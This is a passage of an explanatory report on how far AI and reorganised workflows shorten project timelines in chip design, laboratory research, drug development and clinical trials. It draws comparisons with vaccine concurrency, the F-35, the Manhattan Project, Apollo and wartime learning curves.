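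*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small project that reached tape-out. One person directed a group of AI agents for five weeks and submitted a modest processor design to a shuttle, a shared manufacturing run for many small chips. No human wrote any of the design's RTL. Hickey, an expert in machine-checked proof, says the project shows what one such person could do rather than what others should expect.

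The shuttle closed on 7 September 2026, and the estimated delivery date is 12 May 2027. If the agents had finished in a day instead of five weeks, Hickey's chip would still be due in May, unless it had gone on an earlier shuttle.

Circuit boards are quicker to make than chips, so faster design can shorten the whole project. Quilter used its AI to lay out a Linux computer with 843 parts on two boards. It reports 27 hours of automated layout followed by 38.5 hours of clean-up by an engineer, compared with 428 hours quoted for manual layout. That cuts human work by a factor of 11, or total hours by a factor of 6.5 if the computer's time is included. VentureBeat reports that going from schematic to fabricated boards took one week instead of the typical 11.

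Those figures leave out much of the design. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* reports that an engineer had already chosen the parts, drawn the schematic and set the electrical and physical limits. It also notes that all the data came from Quilter. The boards were a new version of an existing computer, so the engineer knew that the basic arrangement could work. The 428 hours are a quotation for doing the job manually, which nobody did for comparison.

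### Where do independent engineers see gains?

Engineers outside these companies tend to describe narrower benefits. Igor Markov, who researches chip design software, gives the example of the metal networks that carry power across a chip. Engineers often describe these networks in ordinary language, and someone then has to translate the description into a form that software can use. Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that AI cuts this translation from a couple of days to a couple of hours, but someone still has to check the result.

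Markov is more optimistic about using AI to manage the design process, for instance by recognising early that a long run will fail. This matches Ho's account of agents working overnight. Markov also warns that a model asked for the "best" chip, without an exact definition of "best", will produce a different unhelpful result each time.

Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar, at the University of California, Berkeley, have used AI to invent new logic. Their system searched for a better rule for deciding which data a processor should keep in its cache, a small store of fast memory. In two days it found one that beat the best previous rule by 5.3% on a set of Google workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had studied heavily, it took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement. Karandikar says people still provided a lot of guidance and most of the high-level ideas.

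Nikolić expects engineers to spend some of the time they save on designs they would not otherwise have attempted. The older AI tools may already have had this effect. Synopsys reports that engineers have designed more than 100 production chips with its 2020 tool, with productivity gains of more than threefold. If those gains had applied to whole projects, the usual project length in the industry should have fallen to well under a year. Yet Ho still put it at 18 to 24 months in 2026. Either the tool sped up only a few steps, or engineers used the time they saved to build more complicated chips.

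### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all the large speed-ups were reported by companies that sell the AI, the chip or both. Companies are also more likely to announce a nine-month design than one that used the same tools and took two years. None of these cases includes a matched control, in which a similar team designs the same chip without AI. Running one would be very expensive for a leading-edge chip, but companies could do it for circuit boards or small processors.

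Better evidence would come from companies publishing dates for every project, including the slow ones, before and after they adopted the tools. Until then, a roughly twofold speed-up from first code to tape-out is a reasonable estimate for a strong team with an experienced partner and a fairly conservative design, but not a safe one for the industry as a whole. The much larger speed-ups apply to narrower tasks.

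### What happens after tape-out?

Jalapeño's first chips started running about six months after tape-out. An advanced wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, and engineers then package and test the chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that qualification for production was still under way in August, nine months after tape-out.

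Experience seems to matter at least as much here as fast design. Nvidia taped out its rival Rubin chip in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño, and was starting to ship systems to customers by August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI had only engineering samples then. Jalapeño also has to compete with other AI chips for scarce packaging capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Futurum Group thinks this could limit deployment more than design did.

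The wait also limits how often engineers can learn from a finished chip. Suppose manufacture takes six months and a team tests each chip before designing the next. Each generation then takes 24 to 30 months at the old norm and 15 months at Jalapeño's pace. Even if AI designed the chip instantly, it would still take six months. Teams can avoid some of the wait by overlapping generations, as OpenAI is doing, but then they have to commit to much of the second design before they know what was wrong with the first.

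### Could human-level AI speed up the factories?

Making many more chips requires more factory capacity. An advanced factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine costs about $300 million, and customers order them 12 to 18 months ahead.

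An engineer who develops AI for an American chip factory has used these limits to argue that even human-level AI would not greatly speed up manufacturing. The engineer assumes AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates its effect over the next two to three years.

| | Yearly growth in capacity now | With human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4% to 9.1% |
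| Advanced chips | 14% | 16.8% to 18.2% |

For advanced chips, this would shorten the time needed to double capacity from 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5 years. The engineer expects capable humanoid robots to make little difference, because advanced factories have already automated almost everything except maintenance and repair.

The physical limits are real, but the engineer doesn't derive the growth figures from them and admits that the figures are ultimately a guess. The argument also depends heavily on the short period. A factory not yet under construction will rarely be producing chips within three years, however well it is planned. Over ten years, the result depends on how quickly ASML and its suppliers can expand. The engineer puts ASML's capacity at about 65 of these machines a year, and would reconsider if AI helped it reach 200 within two years.

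Factories could also get more from the machines they have. When a factory introduces a new process, many of its chips are faulty at first, and engineers usually spend one to two years running wafers, studying the defects and adjusting the process. AI could shorten this period if it chose better experiments. If engineers needed three runs in a row instead of six, they would save nine months, even though each run would still take three months. Raising the share of working chips from 70% to 90% would increase output by 29% with no new factory. Engineers already achieve much of this improvement without AI, so only additional or earlier improvement would count as a speed-up.

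Counting chips also leaves out improvements in what each chip can do. If AI-assisted design added 10% a year to the useful work done by the chips from each wafer, 14% growth in wafers would produce about 25% growth in computing. That is more than the engineer expects human-level AI to achieve in the factories. However, chips already in data centres would not improve, and better designs would still have to wait for a production slot at the factory.

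## How much faster does AI make laboratory research and drug development?

Biologists wait throughout a project for cells to grow or patients to respond, while chip engineers do much of their waiting at the end, after tape-out. Biologists also often can't plan the next experiment until the last one finishes. So the effect of AI on a biology project depends on how the project's time is divided between thinking, handling samples and waiting.

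Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, tried to estimate all three. They considered language models and the agents and robots that use them, but not specialised programs such as AlphaFold. They divided a project into nine tasks: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They classed running the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive work.

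This classification overstates the time AI alone would save, because approval and publication consist mostly of waiting. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. If AI cut each review to minutes, it would save those six hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals also changed how they work.

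### What do the reported speed-ups measure?

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched five years of research, up to March 2025, and found 20 usable speed-up figures in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or very high, meaning above 10 for physical work and above 50 for cognitive work. Their review includes these examples:

| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or automation | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
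| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Engineering a protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 |
| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10 to 12 hours | 5 minutes | 120 to 140 |
| Writing an encyclopaedia-style article | 10 to 40 hours | 8 minutes | 75 to 300 |
| A complete study done on computers | 7 to 14 weeks | 8 hours | 150 to 300 |

The protein project achieved a modest speedup, and the more dramatic figures for it are estimates. The work took six months, including shipping delays. The developers estimated that it would take two months with better planning, and one or two weeks if the system ran continuously, which would be 15 to 50 times faster than usual.

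The figures are also based on different measures of time. The article's 10 to 40 hours are hours of work, while the 7 to 14 weeks for the computer study include nights and weekends. Counting 40-hour weeks instead would reduce that speed-up to between 35 and 70 times. Either measure is reasonable, but forecasting when a project will finish requires calendar time for both methods.

Some comparisons also give the automated method a head start. One PhD student reported using a robotic platform to repeat years of earlier work in a week, about 100 times faster. But the student already knew which experiments were worth doing, and finding that out may have taken most of the original time.

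From this evidence, Hebenstreit and colleagues built two scenarios. In the first, current AI could double the speed of both cognitive and physical work. In the second, a future AI that does expert-level research with little supervision makes cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues call these values conservative because some reports are higher. But the high figures come from the tasks best suited to automation, so in the second scenario they assume that every task will eventually speed up about as much as those did.

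The doubling, on the other hand, may already be out of date, since METR's time horizons have grown so much since the review ended.

### What happens to a three-year project?

The team then applied the formula for compressible and incompressible time to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive work takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, three of which are incompressible because something has to grow or develop. The table gives the new length in months.

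| | Laboratory work at the old speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at the old speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Current AI shortens the project to 19.5 months, a 1.8-fold speed-up, and the future AI shortens it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster but the laboratory doesn't change, the project takes 12.2 months, a threefold speed-up. Only about a week of that time is thinking, so even instant thinking would save just one more week.

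The tenfold result depends heavily on the assumption that only three months are incompressible. Those months make up 8% of the original project but 83% of the shortened one. If nine of the twelve laboratory months were incompressible, as they might be in a study of ageing mice, the project would take 9.4 months with the future AI instead of 3.6. Waiting for other people has a similar effect. If six of the 24 cognitive months were spent in queues for approval and peer review, and AI did not shorten them, the project would take 9.5 months.

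Scientists can avoid some of these delays. They often post papers online before peer review, so others can build on them sooner. A good simulation might also replace a slow experiment, a possibility the Vienna model leaves out. So the three months are a fixed minimum only as long as researchers need that experiment.

### What did working biologists think?

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight biomedical researchers to compare these assumptions with a project each had led and published in a prominent journal. The projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project, and about 73% of that time was cognitive work.

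Most of the researchers thought the future speed-ups were too high for the central scientific work. All seven who answered about designing experiments said so, as did seven of eight for running experiments and seven of eight for forming hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the speed-up for ethics approval plausible, as did four of eight for writing papers.

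One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had measured an effect three months after treatment, a wait that no tool could have shortened. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

Someone who considers a 100-fold speed-up exaggerated may still expect a tenfold one, but the survey didn't ask for alternative figures. If cognitive work became 10 times faster and compressible laboratory work five times faster, the imaginary project would take 7.2 months, still a fivefold speed-up. So the researchers could be right about every task and the project could still become much shorter, provided that little of it is incompressible. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and their expertise was in past projects rather than the capabilities of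 future AI.

### How does a self-driving laboratory work?

The large speed-ups for physical work come mostly from automation. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) breaks the cycle into seven steps. In a search for a catalyst that uses light to release hydrogen from water, they might look like this:

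1. The software builds a model from the results so far. For each possible recipe, the model predicts how much hydrogen it will release and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. An algorithm picks the next recipes, some because they look promising and some because their results are hard to predict.
3. The software converts the recipes into instructions, such as how many milligrams of powder to dispense.
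4. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients and shine light on the samples.
5. Instruments measure the hydrogen and the software analyses the readings.
6. The software updates the model with the new results.
7. The cycle starts again.

Language models now help write the instructions in some of these laboratories. This reduces the programming needed, but a mistake can waste a run, break equipment or create a hazard.

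The Vienna review includes a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. A person would have needed about half a day for each, or 344 days, so the robot was about 43 times faster. If its 43 batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, which is no quicker than a person's half-day, so the robot's advantage came entirely from handling 16 samples together and working day and night.

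Raising throughput, the number of experiments finished per day, shortens a project much less when each round of experiments depends on the last than when the experiments are independent. Suppose a biologist needs eight rounds to improve a cell line, and each takes two weeks because the cells have to grow. A robot that tests 100 times as many cells still needs two weeks per round. If the extra data cut the number of rounds to four, the hundredfold increase in throughput would halve the project from 16 weeks to eight.

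Researchers also measure how well the software chooses experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) discusses an "acceleration factor", which compares how many experiments, rather than how much time, two methods need to reach the same result. A method that needs 16 experiments instead of 96 has an acceleration factor of six, but a laboratory that can test 96 samples on one plate saves no time by running fewer. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends reporting throughput alongside how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and the cost of failures and retries.

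Setting up the robots also takes time and money, so they suit long searches with a fixed procedure better than exploratory projects that change direction every few weeks. The Vienna team notes that academic research often changes direction like this.

### A-Lab and the problem of checking

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known and most disputed self-driving laboratory for materials. It makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Software trained on published papers suggests a recipe, robots try it, and a machine measures how the product scatters X-rays. Other software compares the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If the match is poor, the system tries another recipe.

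Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as new. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

The critics argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also pointed out that the computer predictions of the target materials gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. This disorder changes the material, and the critics thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples more thoroughly, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous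 laboratory could do.

Both sides agree that the robots made the powders quickly, but they disagree about what the powders were. Identifying a powder is harder to automate than making it. If an expert needed one day to check each of the 58 products, checking would take 58 days, more than three times as long as the robots' work. The speed-up in discovering materials would then depend mainly on how fast the expert could check them.

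### One drug from target to Phase III

Drug developers have a similar problem on a larger scale, since they can only find out whether a drug works by giving it to patients. Rentosertib, from the biotech company Insilico Medicine, is a good test of how much AI shortens the whole process, because the company has published dates for nearly every stage. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

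*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the drug. One AI system ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of gene interactions and the text of papers and grant applications. Its top choice was TNIK, a protein nobody had studied as a target for this disease. The team had tested the system by training it on data from before a chosen date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies later took up. This resembles hindcasting, but it tests whether the system can predict which targets will interest companies, and those targets often turn out not to work.

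A second AI system designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first promising ones bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so chemists had to make and test improved versions. Insilico went from choosing the target to naming a preclinical candidate, a molecule ready for formal safety testing, in about 18 months.

The size of this speed-up depends on the baseline. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a norm of at least five to six years, which makes Insilico more than three times as fast. But Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average as 2.5 to 4 years, which makes it only 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast. In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, puts the usual time at about four and a half years and says that working in China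 can save roughly two of them because of its skilled workforce and research facilities. If rentosertib got the full two-year saving, AI reduced the remaining two and a half years to one and a half.

The table extends the timeline to clinical trials, using dates from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and later announcements. The company has given both April and June 2023 as the start of Phase IIa, so two of the durations are ranges.

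| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to February 2021 | From target to preclinical candidate | 18 months |
| February 2021 to spring 2023 | Animal safety tests, then trials in healthy volunteers (Phase I) | 26 to 28 months |
| Spring 2023 to August 2024 | Phase IIa: 71 patients, each treated for 12 weeks | 14 to 16 months |
| August 2024 to September 2026 | Between the last Phase IIa visit and the first Phase III dose | 25 months |
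| September 2026 to the end of 2029 | Phase III, as planned: 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks | about 39 months |

The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial should run until the end of 2029. Approval would therefore come around 2030, about 11 years after Insilico chose the target.

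If the first stage had taken five to six years instead of 18 months, the whole project would have taken about 15 years, so AI would have made it about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. With Insilico's own industry average for the first stage, the project would have been only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. The gap between Phase IIa and Phase III alone lasted longer than the first stage. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip a Phase IIb trial in China, and without that choice of trial strategy the gap might have been even longer.

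Rentosertib may also fail. In Phase IIa, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests that the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. The Phase III trial is large enough to show much more clearly whether the drug works.

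Insilico has since become faster at finding candidates, now averaging 13 months from the start of a project. It named nine in roughly the first eight months of 2026. That count measures throughput, since the company works on many projects at once, and all nine candidates still have to go through trials.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the most-cited count of clinical trial successes among AI-discovered drugs. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in this count, 21 of 24 drugs (87%) succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 (40%) succeeded in Phase II.

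Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, which depend largely on the molecule. Phase II tests whether it helps patients, which also depends on whether the target matters in the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the two results as evidence that AI is good at designing molecules but doesn't yet reduce uncertainty about biology.

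That explanation is plausible, but AI companies could have a high Phase I success rate without being any better at designing drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

The Phase II result is even harder to interpret because people compare it with different baselines. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats 40% as close to the historical average. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the investment-data firm PitchBook that compares the same 40% with a current average of 29% and counts it as an improvement. The 40% represents four successes in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, so the data are consistent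 with both interpretations. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45% for AI companies, compared with 29% for the industry, but this is also based on limited data.

*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) makes a more useful comparison, between AI programmes at small and emerging drug companies and other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had completed Phase III to compare. The AI group was small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

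Better Phase I results alone don't bring many more drugs to market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25% to 30% pass Phase III. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance of passing all three. If 87% of drugs passed Phase I, the chance would rise to only about 8%.

Several AI drugs have already failed to help patients enough. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which showed limited efficacy. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get beyond an early trial. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, has a commercial interest in promoting AI drugs, but he told City News Service that they have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage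 trials.

Zasocitinib, an AI-designed pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had the strongest clinical result of 2026. In a trial against Sotyktu, an existing pill, it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, so zasocitinib could be the first.

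It is debatable whether zasocitinib should count as an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that the drug's discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and that there is no agreed standard for how much AI a drug needs to qualify. Zasocitinib also acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, so doctors already knew that blocking this protein helps. Its success is good evidence that computers can help to design a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib will be a harder test, because AI chose the target as well.

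### What sets the length of a trial?

Faster discovery has not yet shortened clinical development across the industry. The median time from first human trial to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Most drugs that were approved in 2025 entered trials around 2015, so we can learn little from these figures about the effect of using today's AI in discovery. But AI that sped up the trials themselves could already have shortened these times somewhat.

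According to the FDA, Phase I typically takes several months, Phase II up to two years and Phase III one to four years. Even at the upper end, the total is less than seven years. Repeated trials, gaps between trials and regulatory review take up the rest of the ten years. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps had grown by three months.

Recruitment is often the slowest part of a trial. The average time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, partly because the mix of trials changed. Cancer trials recruited faster than before, but they also made up a larger share of the total, which cancelled out the gain.

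The time needed depends on three numbers:

recruitment time = patients needed / (number of sites × patients per site per month)

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in about nine months, or roughly one patient per site every three months. At that rate, the 47 sites in Phase III would take 19 months to enrol 320 patients. The last patient would then need a year of treatment, bringing the total to 31 months. The plan allows about 39, presumably because sites open at different times and researchers need to check and analyse the data.

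The number of patients depends on how large an effect the drug has. For a trial that compares the averages of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / expected difference)²

If a drug's effect is twice as large and patients vary just as much, the trial needs only a quarter as many patients. So a much better drug can finish its trials sooner, even if doctors run trials the same way as before.

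Some trials end once enough events, such as heart attacks, have occurred to compare the groups. Suppose a trial needs 300 events and 5% of its 2,000 patients have one each year. That is 100 events a year, so the trial takes three years after everyone has joined. With 4,000 patients it would take a year and a half, although recruiting the extra patients might use up the time saved. Covid-19 vaccine trials reached their targets quickly partly because infections were so common.

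### Which parts could better prediction or new rules shorten?

AI can help hospitals search their records for suitable patients. If it doubled the rate of recruitment for rentosertib's Phase III trial, the trial would finish about nine months sooner.

AI might also predict who will respond to a drug. If a drug works in only half of patients and a test can identify them, testing the drug in that half alone would double the average effect, so the trial would need a quarter as many patients. Each site would find suitable patients half as often, so recruitment would take half as long, rather than a quarter. The evidence would then cover only the patients the test selects, who may be the right group to treat anyway.

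The gaps between trials look easier to shorten than the trials themselves, because no patients have to be followed during them. AI could prepare documents and analyse results sooner, but companies also use the gaps to raise money, decide which drugs to continue and negotiate with regulators. If Insilico had cut its 25-month gap to six months and recruited twice as fast in Phase III, it would have saved about two years and four months. That is close to the most time AI saved in discovery, measured against the company's own figure for the industry average.

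Follow-up is harder to shorten. Rentosertib's Phase III treats each patient for 52 weeks because doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts. A 12-week trial would save about nine months, but it could end before the benefit fades or a side effect appears. Regulators sometimes accept an early measurement in place of the outcome that matters most to patients. Rentosertib's trial already does something similar, since its main measure is yearly loss of lung capacity rather than survival. Researchers might use AI to find a measurement that shows the result sooner, but they would have to show that it predicts what happens to patients later before a trial could rely on it.

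Regulators can also shorten their part of the process. Zasocitinib has priority review, which means the FDA aims to decide within six months of an initial check of the application, instead of the standard ten. That saves four months out of a clinical programme that typically takes ten years.

Predicting a trial's result well enough to skip part of the trial could save the most time. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said in September 2026 that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Even so, he would not be surprised if Phase III results were predictable within five years.

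Such predictions could help companies drop bad drugs before spending three years on Phase III. Good drugs would reach patients sooner only if regulators accepted a prediction in place of some trial patients or some months of follow-up. Regulators would probably want to see many correct predictions first. Developers could test a model on old trials, but it may have learned the published results during training. Predicting the results of unfinished trials would be a more convincing test, but those trials take years.

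## Can new ways of organising and staffing the work shorten schedules?

Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in record time, and saved much of that time by changing the order of the work. AI contributed little. The companies began work in January 2020, and Americans outside the trials received the first injections on 14 December. The biology was no faster than usual, since volunteers still needed two doses and doctors still had to watch them for side effects.

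### Overlapping the stages

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which supported six vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the vaccine makers departed from the usual development sequence, though not every company did everything in this table.

| Stage | Usual order | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before trials in people | Some ran alongside human trials, and some companies relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type |
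| Three phases of human trials | One after another | Companies combined phases or ran them at the same time |
| Large-scale manufacture | After the trials succeed | Began during the trials |
| Follow-up of volunteers | Mostly before approval | About two months before emergency authorisation, with more afterwards |

Every company still tested its vaccine in a small group, for safety and antibody response, before giving it to thousands of people.

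Making doses before the trial results arrive is a form of concurrency, and the doses may prove useless. The government took on much of that risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

Suppose a trial and the first large production run each take six months, the production run costs $1 billion, and the vaccine has an even chance of working. Doing both at once, rather than one after the other, delivers doses six months sooner if the vaccine works and wastes $500 million on average. That would be hard to justify for a new allergy pill, but it is a small cost for an earlier vaccine when a pandemic is killing thousands of people a day.

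Supporting several vaccines also made it more likely that at least one would succeed. If six vaccines each have an even chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that all six fail is 1 in 64. The real candidates' results were not fully independent, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus. American regulators eventually authorised four of the six.

The eleven months also leave out much earlier work. The first two authorised vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Researchers had studied mRNA for decades, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Other scientists had learned from related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Development took 15 years if counted from 2005. A vaccine for a disease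 without this background would probably have taken much longer, however much the government spent on factories.

Production was still a bottleneck. The government wanted 300 million doses, but companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. Many factories needed the same materials at once, and one waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

### When early production goes wrong

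POGO, a watchdog that investigates government spending, describes the F-35 fighter as one of the most concurrent programmes in history. The Pentagon was on course to have nearly 800 of the aircraft finished or in production before tests had fully proven the design. Frank Kendall, who later criticised digital design, called this "acquisition malpractice" when he was a senior Pentagon buyer.

GAO warned in a 2022 report, which Defense One (2022) describes, that every F-35 built before testing ends adds to the possible repair bill. A year later, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reported that factories were producing more than 125 aircraft a year while simulator delays held up the required tests. At that rate, a fault found two years late is already in more than 250 aircraft. POGO feared that the military would never upgrade some of the earliest jets. GAO later reported that the programme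 didn't reach full-rate production, the point at which a design has shown acceptable performance and reliability, until March 2024.

By then the programme had repeated the problem with an upgrade. Lockheed Martin was building F-35s with new computers before the software for them was ready. The Pentagon refused new aircraft for a year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they went straight from the factory into storage. Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with cut-down software. A year later officials expected the first combat-capable deliveries in 2026, three years late, according to Defense One (2025). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the wider modernisation that depends on these computers was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years behind. Concurrency doesn't explain all of that, because the hardware and software problems would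 have caused delays even if development had finished before production began.

Early production allowed the US Marine Corps to declare its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, almost nine years before full-rate production. Concurrency gave the military aircraft early, but they were incomplete, and the finished ones came late. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how badly the military needed aircraft in 2015.

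Concurrency worked better for vaccines than for fighters because, if a trial failed, the companies could throw the doses away and ship another vaccine. Tests of a fighter usually show that it needs changes, and the military has to make them to hundreds of aircraft it can't throw away.

Overlapping stages can also save only a limited amount of time. If testing and production each take three years, overlapping them completely cuts the total from six years to three. If the factory then has to redo half its work because of the test results, the total rises to four and a half years, and the project pays for that work twice. A forecaster who sees a plan with overlapping stages should therefore ask how likely the first stage is to change the product.

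### Spending more money

People who want faster progress on energy or AI often call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
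| Period | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost, in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo, both crash programmes, were very fast. President Roosevelt gave final approval for an atomic bomb in December 1942, and scientists tested one two years and seven months later, in July 1945. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

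Nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, but the Manhattan Project had the money to pursue both in parallel, so the army built huge plants for each. This is the same strategy as supporting six vaccines, and it was just as expensive. The project cost $2.2 billion at the time, about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million, which covered costs only to 1944.

These two programmes make a poor reference class for an ordinary technology, because people remember them for having succeeded. They also had advantages that money alone doesn't provide. Each had one clear goal and the government as its only customer, so the bomb and the Moon rocket didn't have to be cheap enough to sell commercially. Energy researchers, by contrast, had to reduce dependence on oil, protect the environment and produce something private companies would buy, and these aims sometimes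 conflicted.

Annual spending doesn't explain the difference. From 1975 to 1980 the energy programme averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo. Its funding then fell as oil became cheaper, so we can't tell from it what twelve years at Apollo's level would have achieved. Paz-Soldan makes the same complaint about fusion.

A forecaster could reasonably use Apollo as a precedent for a technology with a government buyer, a single goal and most of the basic science in place. The technology would also need comparable funding, which at 0.4% of American GDP would now be roughly $120 billion a year. For other technologies, Apollo is better evidence that a fast schedule is possible than that it is likely.

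### Learning by making more

A government can also order far more of a product and hope manufacturers learn as they build. Wright's law implies that this should work, but the hindcasts did not establish to what extent higher production causes lower costs.

American factories in the Second World War provide a better test. Military needs largely determined how much they made, whatever the price, and output didn't grow in step with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used an unusually large collection of these records to separate the effect of experience from other progress. A simple formula shows the idea:

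yearly fall in cost = b × yearly growth in cumulative production + c

Here b measures learning from experience, and c measures technological progress that would have happened anyway. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could estimate each one separately because growth in production varied. They found that both mattered, in roughly similar proportions.

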